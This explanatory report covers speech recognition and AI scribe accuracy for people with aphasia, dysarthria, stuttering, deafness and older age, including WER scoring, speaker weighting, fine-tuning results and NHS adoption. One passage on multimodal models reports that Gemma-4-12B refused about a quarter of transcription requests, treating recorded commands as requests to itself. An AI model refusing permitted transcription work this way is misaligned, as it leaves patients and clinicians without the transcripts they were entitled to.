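# Speech recognition errors for disabled and older speakers, and whether average accuracy tests and spot checks can find them

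## How speech becomes a transcript and a summary, and how errors are counted

Automatic speech recognition (ASR) is software that turns recorded speech into text. Captioning, dictation and voice assistants all use it. So do AI scribes, which record a conversation, transcribe it with ASR and use a language model to write a note or summary. Doctors use AI scribes in consultations, and social workers use them in meetings with the people they support. The notes go into medical and social care records. Many people with speech and language disabilities, and some older people, get much worse transcripts than a system's published accuracy suggests.

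### From sound to text

A microphone delivers sound to a computer as a long list of numbers, typically 16,000 for each second. The software cuts the list into overlapping slices, each about a fortieth of a second long, and works out how much energy each slice has at each frequency. In one common design a neural network called the encoder takes in the resulting picture of the sound, and a second network, the decoder, writes the text piece by piece. At every step the decoder gives each word or word fragment in its vocabulary a probability, which depends on the sound and on the text so far. For a sound *x* and a text of *n* pieces, the probability of the whole text is

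P(y₁ … yₙ | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(yₙ | x, y₁ … yₙ₋₁)

and the software looks for a text that makes this product large.

Both networks learn from very large amounts of recorded speech paired with transcripts. OpenAI trained the first version of its Whisper model, released in 2022, on 680,000 hours of audio from the web. Most transcribed recordings contain typical speech, such as broadcasts, lectures and audiobooks, so the model trains on a great deal of clear adult speech and very little slurred or halting speech.

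Because each probability depends partly on the preceding words, the decoder favours word sequences that are common in its training text, which usually helps. Suppose a patient says "I keep choking at night". To use invented odds, if the speech is clear, the sound might favour "choking" over "coughing" by 50 to 1, while the context favours "coughing", the more common complaint, by 5 to 1. Multiplying the two gives odds of 10 to 1 for "choking". If the consonants are blurred, the sound might favour "choking" by only 2 to 1. The combined odds are then 5 to 2 for "coughing", and the transcript contains a fluent sentence with the wrong symptom. Current systems learn sound and context together instead of multiplying two separate numbers, but the trade-off is the same. The weaker the evidence from the sound, the more the transcript depends on which words are likely in context, and in some cases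 a model writes whole phrases that nobody spoke.

### The speakers concerned

Dysarthria is slurred, weak or irregular speech caused by impaired control of the speech muscles, and it sounds different depending on the cause. Parkinson's disease tends to make the voice quiet, breathy and flat in pitch, with imprecise consonants and sometimes short rushes of fast speech. In amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS, the most common form of motor neurone disease), speech becomes slow, strained and nasal. It also deteriorates, often within months, so a system that recognises someone's speech well may fail for the same person later that year. Cerebral palsy, caused by brain damage before, during or soon after birth, can bring distorted vowels, abrupt changes of loudness and breaks in the middle of words, and two people with the diagnosis may sound nothing alike. A stroke often weakens one side of the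 face and tongue, which slurs the consonants. In all of these conditions, the acoustic differences between speech sounds are smaller or shifted, and the encoder was trained on few recordings of such speech.

Aphasia is a language disorder, usually caused by stroke or brain injury, that impairs finding, forming or understanding words. The individual sounds may be clear, but the word sequences differ from those in the training data. Speakers may search a long time for a word, say "fork" when they mean "spoon", use words that do not exist, or reduce a sentence to "wife… hospital… Tuesday". A decoder weighted toward likely sequences will tend to turn such speech into more conventional wording that the speaker did not say and may not have meant.

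People who stutter know what they want to say but repeat sounds, stretch them, or block, which means the mouth is set for a word but no sound comes out. Transcribers commonly leave out repetitions, so the transcripts used to train a model contain little text like "b-b-b-book". The model may drop the repeats, which is often what the speaker would want, or transcribe them as extra words.

People who are deaf from birth or early childhood learn to speak with little or no ability to hear and correct their own voice. As a result, their vowels may be less distinct from one another, they may leave out consonants that are hard to see on the lips, and their pitch and rhythm may be unusual. Strangers understand some deaf speakers easily, while other deaf people do not use speech at all.

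Age changes the voice even without disease. The vocal folds thin and stiffen and the lungs push out less air, so the voice may become quieter, rougher or shaky, and speech often slows. These changes are far milder than severe dysarthria, and many 80-year-olds show hardly any of them. Dementia mostly affects language and timing, at least in the early stages of Alzheimer's disease. People may pause to find a word, say "the thing" instead of a name, repeat a question or leave a sentence unfinished.

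ASR software also has to decide when someone has finished speaking, and it relies on assumptions about how long a pause within a turn can last. In *Toward Fair Speech Technologies*, a survey of more than 400 studies, Lin, Tsai and colleagues (2026) point out that these assumptions suit typical adult conversation. The system can cut off someone who pauses mid-sentence for cognitive reasons, even if it would have recognised every word.

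### From transcript to record

In an AI scribe, ASR is one link in a chain. Jaiswal, Shailya and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Ambient Clinical Scribes in India*, describe the standard sequence:

1. A device records the conversation between patient and clinician.
2. ASR turns the recording into text, and a step called diarisation labels each stretch with its speaker.
3. A large language model rewrites the labelled transcript as a structured note, in medicine typically under four headings: what the patient reports, what the clinician observes, the assessment and the plan.
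4. The clinician may review and correct the text.
5. The note enters the electronic record, where it feeds into prescriptions, billing and later decisions.

Each step can introduce its own errors, and later steps can carry forward earlier ones. A speaker-labelling error can attribute a patient's symptom to the clinician, so that a complaint reads as a clinical finding. The language model can also omit or add information. Because it works mainly from the transcript, Jaiswal and colleagues argue that the quality of the transcript largely determines the quality of the note. If the ASR has wrongly written "coughing", the language model typically has no recording to check it against and will produce a well-formed sentence about a cough.

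Some products do more than transcribe and summarise speech. The second version of NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* lists scribes that also draw on existing health records, assign clinical codes, draft referral letters and suggest follow-up tasks. NHS England wants users to review and approve every output before anyone acts on it. It also warns that the tools may have "varying success" with people who have speech disorders or impairments, and suggests that buyers ask whether a product can handle aphasia and whether it removes long silences from the audio. When a speaker has aphasia, a long silence may be the only sign that they couldn't find a word.

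### How widely health and social care use AI scribes

Surveys of British general practitioners (GPs) differ on how many use AI scribes. *Ambient AI in primary care*, a survey run through the doctors' website Doctors.net.uk, found that 14% of 1,003 GPs were using one in August 2025. *Generative artificial intelligence adoption and the future of the primary care profession* (Blease, Garcia Sanchez and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,004 GPs through the same site in January 2026 and found that 212 of them (21%) used AI to write notes during consultations. *Use of AI scribes in UK primary care* (Derksen, Yekezare and colleagues, 2026) found a much higher share, with 40% of 598 GPs currently using scribes, on average in 60% of their consultations. Its respondents were younger and more often male than the workforce, but that probably does not explain the gap, since the weighted figure was 43%. A survey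 about AI scribes may attract people who use them. The two Doctors.net.uk surveys are the better guide to the trend, although their questions were worded differently. Together, the three surveys put the share in early 2026 between a fifth and two fifths.

Official policy is pushing the number up. NHS England's *NHS backs AI notetaking to free up more face-to-face care* (16 January 2026) urged health service organisations to use a new registry of 19 self-certified suppliers. By 8 October, NHS England's *Ambient Voice Technology Self-Certified Supplier Registry* listed 30. Use has also spread beyond general practice. Shand and Morris (2026), in *Ambient voice technology in health care*, list outpatient clinics, emergency departments and community services among the settings that use or pilot the tools. A national evaluation of uptake is part of a programme that runs until March 2028, according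 to Health Innovation West Midlands' *Ambient Voice Technology (AVT)*, so better figures may not be available for some time.

The American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026) found that 28% of US physicians used AI for billing codes, medical charts or visit notes, up from 21% in 2024. That category includes more than AI scribes.

Figures for social care are rougher. *Transcribing trust* (Parker, 2025) cites a poll-based estimate that about a third of British social workers use AI tools that can transcribe. The charity CARE reports that the Ada Lovelace Institute, the research body where Parker works, later found 85 local authorities using AI transcription in social care. The government has also built its own tool, Minute, and the Local Government Association's *Community led innovation in local government* describes a pilot of it with 25 councils.

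### Word error rate

To measure how well an ASR system does, testers need a reference transcript, a human-checked text of what the speaker said. They line up the ASR transcript against it and count three kinds of error: substitutions (S), where one word stands in place of another; deletions (D), where a word is missing; and insertions (I), where the transcript has an extra word. The word error rate (WER) is the total divided by the number of words in the reference transcript, N:

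WER = (S + D + I) / N

A patient might say "I did not take the white tablet yesterday", which an ASR system transcribes as "I did take the right tablet yesterday morning".

| Reference | I | did | not | take | the | white | tablet | yesterday | – |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASR | I | did | – | take | the | right | tablet | yesterday | morning |
| Error | | | D | | | S | | | I |

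There is one error of each kind and the reference has eight words, so WER is 3/8, or 37.5%. Scoring software uses the alignment with the fewest errors.

WER counts the three errors equally, although the lost "not" reverses what the patient said about their medicine, while "right" for "white" might only puzzle a reader for a moment. Derksen and colleagues mention clinicians' reports of scribes making a similar error, mistaking "did" for "did not". Researchers therefore sometimes add a semantic score, which measures how much of the speaker's meaning a transcript keeps. WER can also exceed 100%, because there is no limit on insertions. If a patient says "No" and the transcript has "No thank you", WER is 200%.

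For disfluent speech, WER depends heavily on how the human transcriber handled the disfluencies. If someone who stutters says "I I I want to go home" and the ASR system returns "I want to go home", a reference that keeps every repetition gives two deletions in seven words, or a WER of 29%. If the transcriber left the repetitions out, the WER is zero. A second system that transcribed every repetition would have a WER of zero against the full reference and 40% against the shortened one. Two studies of stuttering can therefore report quite different figures for the same software without either being wrong.

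### Pooled and speaker-averaged figures

Testers also have to combine many speakers into one number, and there are two usual ways to do it. Pooled WER adds up all the errors and divides by all the words, so people who talk more count for more. Speaker-averaged WER is the mean of each speaker's own rate, so each person counts once. Here are two speakers, the second of whom talks slowly and says much less:

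| | Words in reference | Errors | WER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speaker A | 900 | 45 | 5% |
| Speaker B | 100 | 40 | 40% |
| Pooled | 1,000 | 85 | 8.5% |
| Speaker-averaged | | | 22.5% |

The two summary figures come from the same recordings and the same errors, but one is more than two and a half times the other. Speaker B spoke a tenth of the words, so B has a weight of one tenth in the pooled figure.

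Dysarthria and aphasia often make people speak slowly and in short utterances, so pooled WER tends to give the least weight to the people with the highest error rates. The same can happen in a consultation where a fluent clinician does most of the talking and the patient answers in a few words. Speaker-averaged WER is noisier, because a single error moves the rate of someone who says only ten words by ten percentage points. Pooled WER is the right measure of how many words in an archive are wrong, but the speaker-averaged figure is better for predicting how a system will do with the next patient, and the separate rates are better still.

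Comparing error rates between groups became a prominent test in 2020, when Koenecke and colleagues at Stanford published *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition*. They ran interviews with Black and white Americans through ASR systems from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft. The average WER was 35% for the Black speakers and 19% for the white speakers.

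## Measured error rates for people with speech and language disabilities

### Aphasia

Koenecke later helped run a similar comparison for people with aphasia. Mei, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Addressing Auditing Pitfalls in Automatic Speech Recognition Technologies*, used AphasiaBank, a research archive of interviews in which people with and without aphasia retell stories and describe pictures. They cut the interviews into 6,185 audio files, each containing one speaking turn, with 4,342 from 321 speakers with aphasia and 1,843 from 216 speakers without it. In the first two weeks of October 2023, they ran every file through six services from Amazon, AssemblyAI, Google, Microsoft, Rev AI and OpenAI (Whisper).

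Speakers with aphasia averaged 27 words in 39 seconds per turn, against 100 words in 71 seconds for the controls, so they spoke at about half the speed. Microsoft's default model stopped transcribing during their long pauses, so a customer using it would have lost whatever came after the pause. The researchers had to switch to a version for continuous speech.

All six services did worse on aphasic speech than on control speech, with gaps in pooled WER of 6 to 10 percentage points. Rev AI had the lowest rates, at 12% for speakers with aphasia and 6% for controls, and Microsoft had the highest, at 17% and 9%. The gap remained when the researchers compared 1,224 files from each group, matched for age, gender, race, education, background noise and number of words. In a regression that separated the effect of aphasia from that of silence in the recording, aphasia added 6.6 points to WER. The same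 regression gave a recording that is half silence an estimated WER about nine points higher than one that is a tenth silence. Long pauses are often part of aphasia, so the 6.6 points exclude some of its effect on WER.

The group average also covers very different people. Clinicians distinguish types of aphasia by how fluently someone speaks and which abilities the injury has damaged. Averaged over the six services, WER rose steeply from the mildest type to the most severe:

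| Group | Typical speech | Speakers | WER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controls | No aphasia | 216 | 7% |
| Anomic | Fluent, with trouble finding words | 98 | 11.7% |
| Conduction | Fluent, with wrong sounds and trouble repeating phrases | 32 | 15.9% |
| Wernicke's | Fluent, with many wrong or non-existent words | 19 | 17.8% |
| Broca's | Short, effortful phrases | 89 | 21.5% |
| Global | Very little speech | 12 | 30.5% |

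The ranking of the six services also changed with the type of aphasia. Whisper came third on anomic aphasia, which is mild, and last on global aphasia, the most severe type. It was also the only service in which the researchers found invented text. The global aphasia ranking is based on only 12 people and 97 files, so it might change with other speakers. The difference between anomic and Broca's aphasia is much more reliable because it is based on 187 people.

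These results are from 2023, and Google, for one, has since reclassified its tested model as a legacy system. Current products probably make fewer errors than these rates suggest. The rise in errors with severity is more likely to have persisted, because errors increase as speech differs more from the models' training data.

### Which words belong in a correct transcript

The aphasia figures depend on what the researchers accepted as correct. One speaker in the archive says "H- h- he he wanted to, they were um, ball" and then restarts with "they were having a ball". A transcriber could keep all of this, or could drop the "um", the broken-off sounds, the repeated "he" and finally the abandoned "they were ball", which leaves "He wanted to, they were having a ball".

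Mei and colleagues put these options to members of a Boston University group for people with aphasia. All six who answered chose the shortest version, agreeing that it best reflected what they had meant to say. The researchers scored the services by that standard, removing fillers, fragments and repetitions from both the reference transcripts and the ASR output before counting errors.

Six people is a small sample, and anyone who can complete an online survey probably has milder aphasia than many of the speakers in the archive. Clinicians may also need transcripts that keep repetitions and false starts, which speech therapists use to diagnose aphasia and follow recovery. Some participants liked the idea of a fuller transcript as a record of their own progress. A scribe that tidies speech by default gives most speakers the text they seem to want but removes evidence that a therapist might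 look for.

The choice of cleaning method can also change which product looks better. On aphasic speech, Whisper made significantly fewer errors than Amazon with minimal cleaning, but Amazon made fewer with the most extensive cleaning. Average error rates differed by no more than two points between cleaning methods, but the two services were close enough for that to reverse their order.

For stuttering the effect is much larger. Toyin, Umesh and Aldarmaki (2026), in *What Counts as an Error?*, tested 11 freely available models on 3,430 samples of interview speech from people who stutter. They scored each model twice, once against a verbatim reference with every repetition and once against an "intended" reference without disfluencies. Three of the models show the problem:

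| Model | WER, intended reference | Rank | WER, verbatim reference | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia Canary-1B-v2 | 13.9% | 1 | 22.0% | 2 |
| Whisper large-v3 | 16.1% | 2 | 25.0% | 3 |
| Nvidia CTC | 27.4% | 5 | 17.2% | 1 |

Canary and Whisper have decoders, which tend to turn stuttered speech into normal sentences. The third model uses a method called CTC, which matches text to each moment of sound and makes little use of the words before it, so its transcripts keep more of the repetitions. Toyin and colleagues see this as a general difference between the two designs. It holds for the best models in their test, but one of the weaker models with a decoder, from the SpeechBrain toolkit, had a lower error rate against the verbatim reference (62%) than against the intended one (73%).

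Smoothing out a stutter can introduce wrong words. One person in the recordings repeated the first sound of "therapy" several times before completing "I had therapy". Canary, the best model at transcribing intended speech, produced "I had the tape, the tape, the repeat." The models performed best on stretched sounds, which leave the word in one piece, and worst on repeated fragments and repeated groups of syllables. Sridhar and Wu (2025), in *J-j-j-just Stutter*, similarly found that Whisper, tested on podcasts featuring people who stutter, did significantly worse on stuttered than on fluent speech, particularly on sound repetitions.

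### Dysarthria

The words a speaker with dysarthria meant are usually less in doubt, and the error rates are far higher. *Benchmarking Commercial Speech Recognition and Multimodal Large Language Models on Dysarthric Speech* (Alsayegh and Masood, 2026) tested eight commercial services on 17 and 18 September 2025. Four were conventional ASR systems: AssemblyAI, Whisper large-v3 and two versions of Deepgram's Nova-3, one for medical vocabulary. The other four were multimodal language models, which accept sound as well as text: OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

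The recordings came from TORGO, a public archive with eight dysarthric speakers, five with cerebral palsy and three with ALS. The researchers kept 732 utterances of at least three words. They scored each utterance separately, capped WER at 100%, and took the mean. They also used semantic scores, such as SeMaScore, which compare numerical representations of the meaning of two texts. A perfect match has a SeMaScore of 100.

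| Dysarthria | Speakers | Utterances | WER, best to worst service | SeMaScore, best to worst service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 2 | 195 | 0.9% to 7.6% | 99 to 97 |
| Moderate | 2 | 253 | 17.7% to 31.6% | 86 to 78 |
| Severe | 4 | 284 | 51.8% to 68.8% | 58 to 39 |

For the two people with mild dysarthria, the leading services had word error rates of 1 to 2%, about as good as on typical speech. For severe dysarthria, no service got below 51%. Deepgram's medical version did no better than its standard one. Both had error rates of 64% on severe dysarthria, and on moderate dysarthria the medical version had 24% and the standard version 22%. The medical version's vocabulary may include more drug names, but that doesn't help if the sounds are unclear.

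A transcript with a high WER can still keep most of the meaning. "She wore warm, fleecy, woolen overalls" became "Okay. She wore warm fleece overalls", a WER of 50%. Such cases were rare, as only 23 of the 1,857 transcripts with a WER of at least 50% scored 70 or more on BERTScore, the researchers' other semantic measure. GPT-4o made a more worrying error when it turned "The misguided souls have lost their way" into the fluent but wrong "The soldiers have lost."

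Error rates also varied within the same group. Across the eight services, about 10% of severe utterances had no errors and 28% reached the 100% error limit. Someone who tries a service on only a sentence or two could easily think it is better or worse than it is.

Four speakers with severe dysarthria are too few to give more than a rough idea of the average error rate for the condition. AssemblyAI, the best service in this group, had error rates of 36%, 48%, 56% and 65% for the four. The usual 95% confidence interval for a mean based on those numbers runs from about 32% to 71%, and it assumes that the four are a random sample of everyone with severe dysarthria. The sample is also too small to rank the services reliably. AssemblyAI beat Whisper by one percentage point overall, but Whisper did better for one of the four speakers.

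In the TORGO test, the word error rate was at least 36% for all four speakers with severe dysarthria on all eight services, and at most 8% for both speakers with mild dysarthria. Every service therefore failed for the same four people, even with a head-worn microphone and little noise. The test doesn't measure how common such people are, and it doesn't cover severe dysarthria from Parkinson's disease or stroke. Its severity labels come from the archive, not from a standard clinical assessment. TORGO has been public since 2012, so developers may also have trained on it, in which case the results for new patients would be worse.

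### Fine-tuning on impaired speech

The best evidence that developers can narrow the gap comes from a much larger collection, the Speech Accessibility Project, which the University of Illinois runs with support from Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft. It records people with Parkinson's disease, ALS, cerebral palsy, Down syndrome or stroke. *The Interspeech 2025 Speech Accessibility Project Challenge* (Zheng, Phukon and colleagues, 2025) describes the rules and results of the project's 2025 competition, which used about 415 hours of speech from 524 people. Teams could fine-tune an existing model, which means training it further on a smaller, specialised set of recordings. The organisers then tested the entries on a private server, using recordings of 50 speakers saying sentences that did not occur in the training data.

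Without fine-tuning, Whisper large-v2 had a WER of 17.82% on the final test, the lowest of the untuned open models the organisers tried. The newer Whisper large-v3 had a WER of 22.81%. Twelve of the 22 teams beat large-v2, and the winning entry had a WER of 8.11%, or 54% fewer errors than large-v2. The winning team's leader, Kaito Takahashi, told the Speech Accessibility Project (2025) that they had only tried "a simple approach". They cut long recordings into sentences, fine-tuned Parakeet, an Nvidia model, and averaged several versions of the result.

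The semantic score also rose, from 75.9 to 88.4 out of 100. The organisers fitted the formula for this score to the judgements of six readers, who rated how well they could follow a speaker's meaning. The score usually agrees with WER, but not always. One system transcribed "how do you spell exercise" as "how do you feel exercise", and another as "how to spell exercise". The first had a lower WER (20% against 40%) but a far lower semantic score (42 against 90).

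Two scoring rules make the 8.11% look better than an ordinary WER would. For each utterance *i* the organisers calculated

WERᵢ = min(1, WER against the full reference, WER against the reference without disfluencies)

and then averaged over utterances, weighted by their number of words. The 1 is a cap of 100%. It stops one runaway output from swamping the total, which is a real danger: in the TORGO test, Gemini 2.5 Flash once produced about 4,000 words for an eight-word sentence. With the cap, an output like that counts as eight errors, the same as a blank transcript, so the score cannot show how much text a model invented.

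The second rule scores each utterance against whichever of two references gives the lower error rate. Models are therefore not penalized for keeping or dropping a stutter, but they are also not penalized for switching between the two styles from one utterance to the next. For the untuned Whisper, the choice of reference changed the score of about 15% of utterances. The same rules applied to every entry, so the comparison between 17.82% and 8.11% is fair, but the 8.11% is not comparable with error rates from other studies.

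A bigger limitation is that people with Parkinson's disease supplied 75.9% of the test speech, because the project was recruiting only them in the months when it made most of the recordings. The final test had too few people with cerebral palsy, Down syndrome or stroke for Zheng and colleagues to report separate results for these groups.

Even among the speakers with Parkinson's disease, the benefits were uneven. Fine-tuning cut the average WER per speaker from 18.5% with untuned Whisper to 9.6% with the winning model, but it reduced the standard deviation by only about a quarter, to 14 points. A standard deviation that far above the mean requires some speakers with very high error rates. For example, if nine speakers in ten had a WER of 5% and the tenth had 50%, the mean would be 9.5% and the standard deviation 13.5 points, though the true distribution may differ. Error rates varied less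 among the speakers with ALS, with a mean of 5.1% and a standard deviation of 3.3 points.

### The second challenge

The project's second competition uses a better mix of speakers. It is one of 16 that the machine learning conference NeurIPS selected for 2026 (Speech Accessibility Project, 2026). The main measure is now the character error rate (CER), which counts wrong characters instead of wrong words and, according to the project's *SAPC2 website*, agrees better with human judgements. The cap and the choice of two references remain.

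*Fine-Tuning a Transducer for Impaired Speech* (Nguyen, Dinh and Phan, 2026) describes one team's entry. Only 13 of the 193 speakers in the hidden tests have Parkinson's disease. On the first of the two tests, the organisers' baseline had a CER of 15.26% and a WER of 21.53%, while the team's best model, another fine-tuned Parakeet, had 7.81% and 11.69%. Fine-tuning again removed about half the errors, this time with a far more varied group of speakers. The remaining WER is higher than in 2025, when the winner had about 6% on the corresponding test. The comparison is rough because the speakers and software differ, but it suggests that the large share of Parkinson's speech lowered the 2025 error rates. Results on the second hidden test were not yet out when the team wrote in November 2026.

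The team also looked at 124 people whose voices were not in the training data, and divided them by how many errors an untuned Whisper large-v3 made on their speech. This table covers only sentences that were new to the fine-tuned model:

| CER with untuned Whisper | Speakers | Parakeet before fine-tuning | Parakeet after fine-tuning | Errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 5% | 37 | 2.4% | 1.9% | 20% |
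| 5 to 15% | 38 | 5.6% | 4.0% | 27% |
| 15 to 30% | 23 | 17.0% | 10.9% | 36% |
| 30% or more | 26 | 51.9% | 30.6% | 41% |

Fine-tuning helped most for the speakers with the highest error rates, but nearly a third of the characters were still wrong for the last group, which included about a fifth of the speakers. That rate was 16 times the first group's. Nguyen and colleagues also found that error rates differed by condition. In a smaller set of 41 speakers, the model they trained for the competition had a CER of about 5% for Parkinson's disease and ALS, 7% for Down syndrome, and between 8% and 9% for cerebral palsy and stroke, though only four of the speakers had had a stroke.

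These results cover only new sentences because many people in the collection read the same prompts, so a test can easily include sentences the model has already learned from other voices. For new speakers, the fine-tuned model had a CER of 2.6% on familiar sentences and 6.4% on new ones. The familiar sentences were not inherently easier, since Parakeet did worse on them than on the new ones before fine-tuning. The higher figure is the relevant one for consultations, where patients will mostly say things that are not in the training set. Even that figure comes from commands, read sentences and answers to set questions, not from conversation.

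### Multimodal models and clinical information

Multimodal language models could in principle help with unclear speech, because they have learned a lot about what people are likely to say and users can give them context about the speech in advance. However, test results so far are discouraging.

In the benchmark by Alsayegh and Masood, GPT-4o was the best service for mild dysarthria, but its WER for severe dysarthria was 60%, eight points worse than AssemblyAI's. This was partly because it switched to another language for 38 of the 284 severe utterances. For example, it transcribed "Usually minus several buttons" as "Lygau mae sawl bacyns", which resembles Welsh. An instruction to transcribe the English verbatim nearly eliminated the switching and lowered the WER to between 53% and 55%, depending on the wording. The Gemini models rarely switched languages, and the same instruction did not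 consistently improve their results. With the longest version of the instruction, Gemini 2.5 Pro's WER for moderate dysarthria rose from 22.5% to 27.1%.

*When Audio-Language Models Fail to Leverage Multimodal Context for Dysarthric Speech Recognition* (Moure, Pokel et al., 2026) compared 25 speech and multimodal models on 11,218 utterances from the Speech Accessibility Project. Without fine-tuning, Qwen3-ASR-1.7B had the lowest WER, 13.4%, and Whisper large-v3, released in 2023, had 14.4%. These rates are much lower than those for severe speakers in TORGO because the sample is milder. Two thirds of it is speech from people with Parkinson's, and only 21 utterances come from people with severe impairment.

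The researchers then gave ten of the multimodal models information about the speaker, starting with the diagnosis and adding clinicians' ratings of features such as imprecise consonants or a breathy voice. None of the ten made real use of it, and five transcribed worse. In tests on two models, another person's profile worked as well as the right one. Gemma-4-12B, a Google model, refused about 24% of utterances with the added information, up from 2.4%. It often responded to recorded commands for a digital assistant as if they were requests to it, and declined to carry them out. These results suggest that typing "patient has dysarthria" into a scribe would probably achieve little and could do harm.

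Fine-tuning also cut the WER of Voxtral-Small, a multimodal model, from 13.9% to 6.7%, again by about half. A version trained with clinical profiles did benefit from them on the hardest utterances. Where the WER had been above 40%, the profile lowered it by nearly 12 points, but it slightly worsened results on easy utterances. To use profiles only where they help, a product would need a way to identify the hard utterances. Moure and colleagues identified them with reference transcripts, which do not exist in ordinary use, and the substitutes they tried did not work.

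OpenAI and Google have released newer models since the September 2025 test, and the ten models given clinical information all have downloadable weights, so neither study shows how the newest commercial models perform.

### Deaf speech and models trained on one voice

There is less evidence for deaf and hard-of-hearing speakers, and the best recent study, *EvolveCaptions* (Wu and Jain, 2025), is mainly about adapting a model to one person. Wu and Jain recruited 12 people aged 25 to 85, ten of whom described themselves as hard of hearing and two as deaf. Each read five scripts of about 600 words aloud while a hearing partner corrected the live captions. After each of the first four scripts, the software generated short sentences containing the words it had got wrong, the speaker recorded them, and the model trained on the recordings for less than a minute.

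The median WER fell from 49.5% on the first script to 34.5% on the fifth, and all 12 people had a lower rate at the end, after each had recorded about five minutes of extra speech. The starting rate is not a fair measure of current products, because the researchers used Whisper-base, a very small model they could retrain quickly. In the first Speech Accessibility Project challenge, Whisper-base had a WER of 31%, compared with 18% for large-v2. With a better model, the error rate would probably start lower, and retraining might reduce it less.

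To cope with poor captions, many participants already slowed down, over-articulated, rehearsed what they would say, or gave up and typed. The oldest, who has had profound hearing loss since birth, had noticed that captions sometimes replaced a word because it did not fit the context. Participants welcomed a system that adapted to them, but one called the recording "tiring", and several would do it for work meetings but not for casual conversation. The hearing partners made about 72 corrections or queries in each session.

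Training on more recordings can bring larger gains. In *DIY Customized Speech Recognition for a Person with Speech Disabilities*, Condado and Lobo (2026) describe a model that Paulo Condado, a researcher with cerebral palsy, built for his own voice. People who don't know Condado usually have great trouble understanding him, but family and close colleagues understand him well, so his speech had to contain patterns that a model could learn. He fine-tuned Whisper on a few hundred recorded utterances, using consumer hardware. On 100 utterances that were not used in training, WER fell from 30% to 12% with Whisper large-v3 and from 49% to 17% with the smaller Whisper medium. An app now transcribes his speech and reads it out in a synthetic voice. These results come from one person, who had the skill to build the system himself, but Condado and Lobo have published instructions so that others can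 try it with a few hours of recordings and a couple of days of computing.

Giving a system a few examples of a person's speech with each request may be quicker than retraining it for each new speaker. Such examples also seem to help when a description of the person's speech does not. Moure and colleagues cite a proprietary system based on Gemini 2.5 Flash that used this method and reached a WER of about 5% on the Speech Accessibility Project's data.

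It is less clear whether contributing recordings to a large shared training set helps the people who are hardest to understand very much. Nguyen and colleagues selected the 30 speakers with the highest error rates from 300 in their training data. The character error rate for these speakers was 5.8% on new recordings of sentences they had already read for the training set, but 29% on new sentences. Choosing speakers by their errors exaggerates the difference, but a model that has learned the sentences someone recorded may still fail when they say something else.

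An AI scribe in a clinic would normally have no earlier recordings of the patient. Five minutes of reading aloud might be reasonable when someone sees the same therapist or social worker every week, but much less so in an emergency department. People with severe aphasia may be unable to read the prompts. Recordings of someone with ALS would also soon go out of date.

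## What is known about older speakers and speakers with dementia

Mei and colleagues point out that people with aphasia are typically over 50. Stroke, Parkinson's disease and dementia also become more common with age, so any large group of older speakers will include some with dysarthria, aphasia or dementia. A study that finds more errors on "elderly speech" may have measured the effects of illness, an ageing voice, or belonging to an older generation.

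### Age, voice and illness

A person's age determines when they learned to talk, though age in years doesn't by itself change the sound of their speech. People born in the 1930s may have stronger regional accents than their grandchildren, and may use words and names that are rare in recordings from the web. A model trained on little speech from that generation could make more errors on those speakers even if they all had healthy voices. This gap in accuracy might disappear as younger generations grow old.

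Ageing can make speech quieter, hoarser, breathier and slower. Quiet speech stands out less from background noise, hoarseness and breathiness blur the differences between sounds, and slow speech gives the software more chances to decide too early that someone has finished. These changes begin at very different ages in different people. Tay, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Back to Basics*, built a test set that tries to isolate them. For English, they took speakers aged 50 or over and selected by hand the clips in which an aged voice was the most noticeable feature, partly to keep dialect out of the comparison. This is a sensible way to study old-sounding voices, but it can't give the error rate for people over 50, many of whom don't sound old.

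Illness can affect the voice in the same ways as aging, and it can also change a speaker's words and their order. Mei and colleagues found in an age-matched comparison that illness can have an effect separate from that of age.

### Do systems make more errors on older adults?

ASR systems usually make more errors on children's speech than on older adults' speech. For *GigaSpeechBench*, Tu, Yang and colleagues (2026) collected English and Mandarin speech from YouTube, with about ten hours from children and ten hours from older adults in each language. In English, 13 of the 14 systems they tested did worse on the children's speech. The lowest WER was 17.9% for children and 13.5% for older adults, both from Alibaba's Qwen models (several of the researchers work for Alibaba). In Mandarin, the lowest character error rates were almost equal, at 9.3% for children and 9.1% for older adults.

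Tu and colleagues conclude that current systems still cope poorly with both age groups. But they had no matching set of middle-aged speakers, so the 13.5% could be due as much to noisy YouTube recordings as to age. As a rough comparison, the lowest WER on their six sets of accented English ranged from 7.0% for Indian speakers to 23.7% for Scottish speakers, which puts the older adults near the middle. The choice of system made more difference, since OpenAI's GPT-4o Transcribe had a WER of 36.9% on the same older speakers.

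Zhang, De Valck and Scharenborg (2026) made a more direct comparison in *Speech recognition performance disparities between Dutch diverse speaker groups*, testing nine systems from Google, Microsoft, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI and three models they had trained themselves. The four Google and Microsoft systems were the versions available in mid-2025, and the other five were older models that anyone can download. The recordings came from Jasmin, a collection of Dutch speech from the Netherlands and Flanders in which the older speakers are 65 or over. Jasmin has no native speakers of working age, so they compared older adults with teenagers. In earlier tests, Dutch systems had done about equally well on teenagers and adults.

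| Native speakers | Task | Systems' results on older adults, compared with teenagers |
|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | Reading aloud | Significantly worse on all 12 |
| Netherlands | Talking to a machine | Significantly worse on 11 of 12 |
| Flanders | Reading aloud | Better on 11 of 12, significantly so on 6 |
| Flanders | Talking to a machine | Mixed, with two significant differences in each direction |

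The Flemish results hardly support Zhang and colleagues' summary, which is that older adults are at a disadvantage in both varieties of Dutch, though a smaller one than children. Fuckner and colleagues tested Whisper large-v2 on the same collection in 2023 and also found more errors for older adults than for teenagers, but they treated the two varieties as one language, so they could not have seen a difference between them. The comparison with children is also less clear-cut than the summary suggests. Children had the highest error rates when reading aloud, but when Dutch speakers talked to a machine, nine of the 12 systems showed no significant difference between children and older adults.

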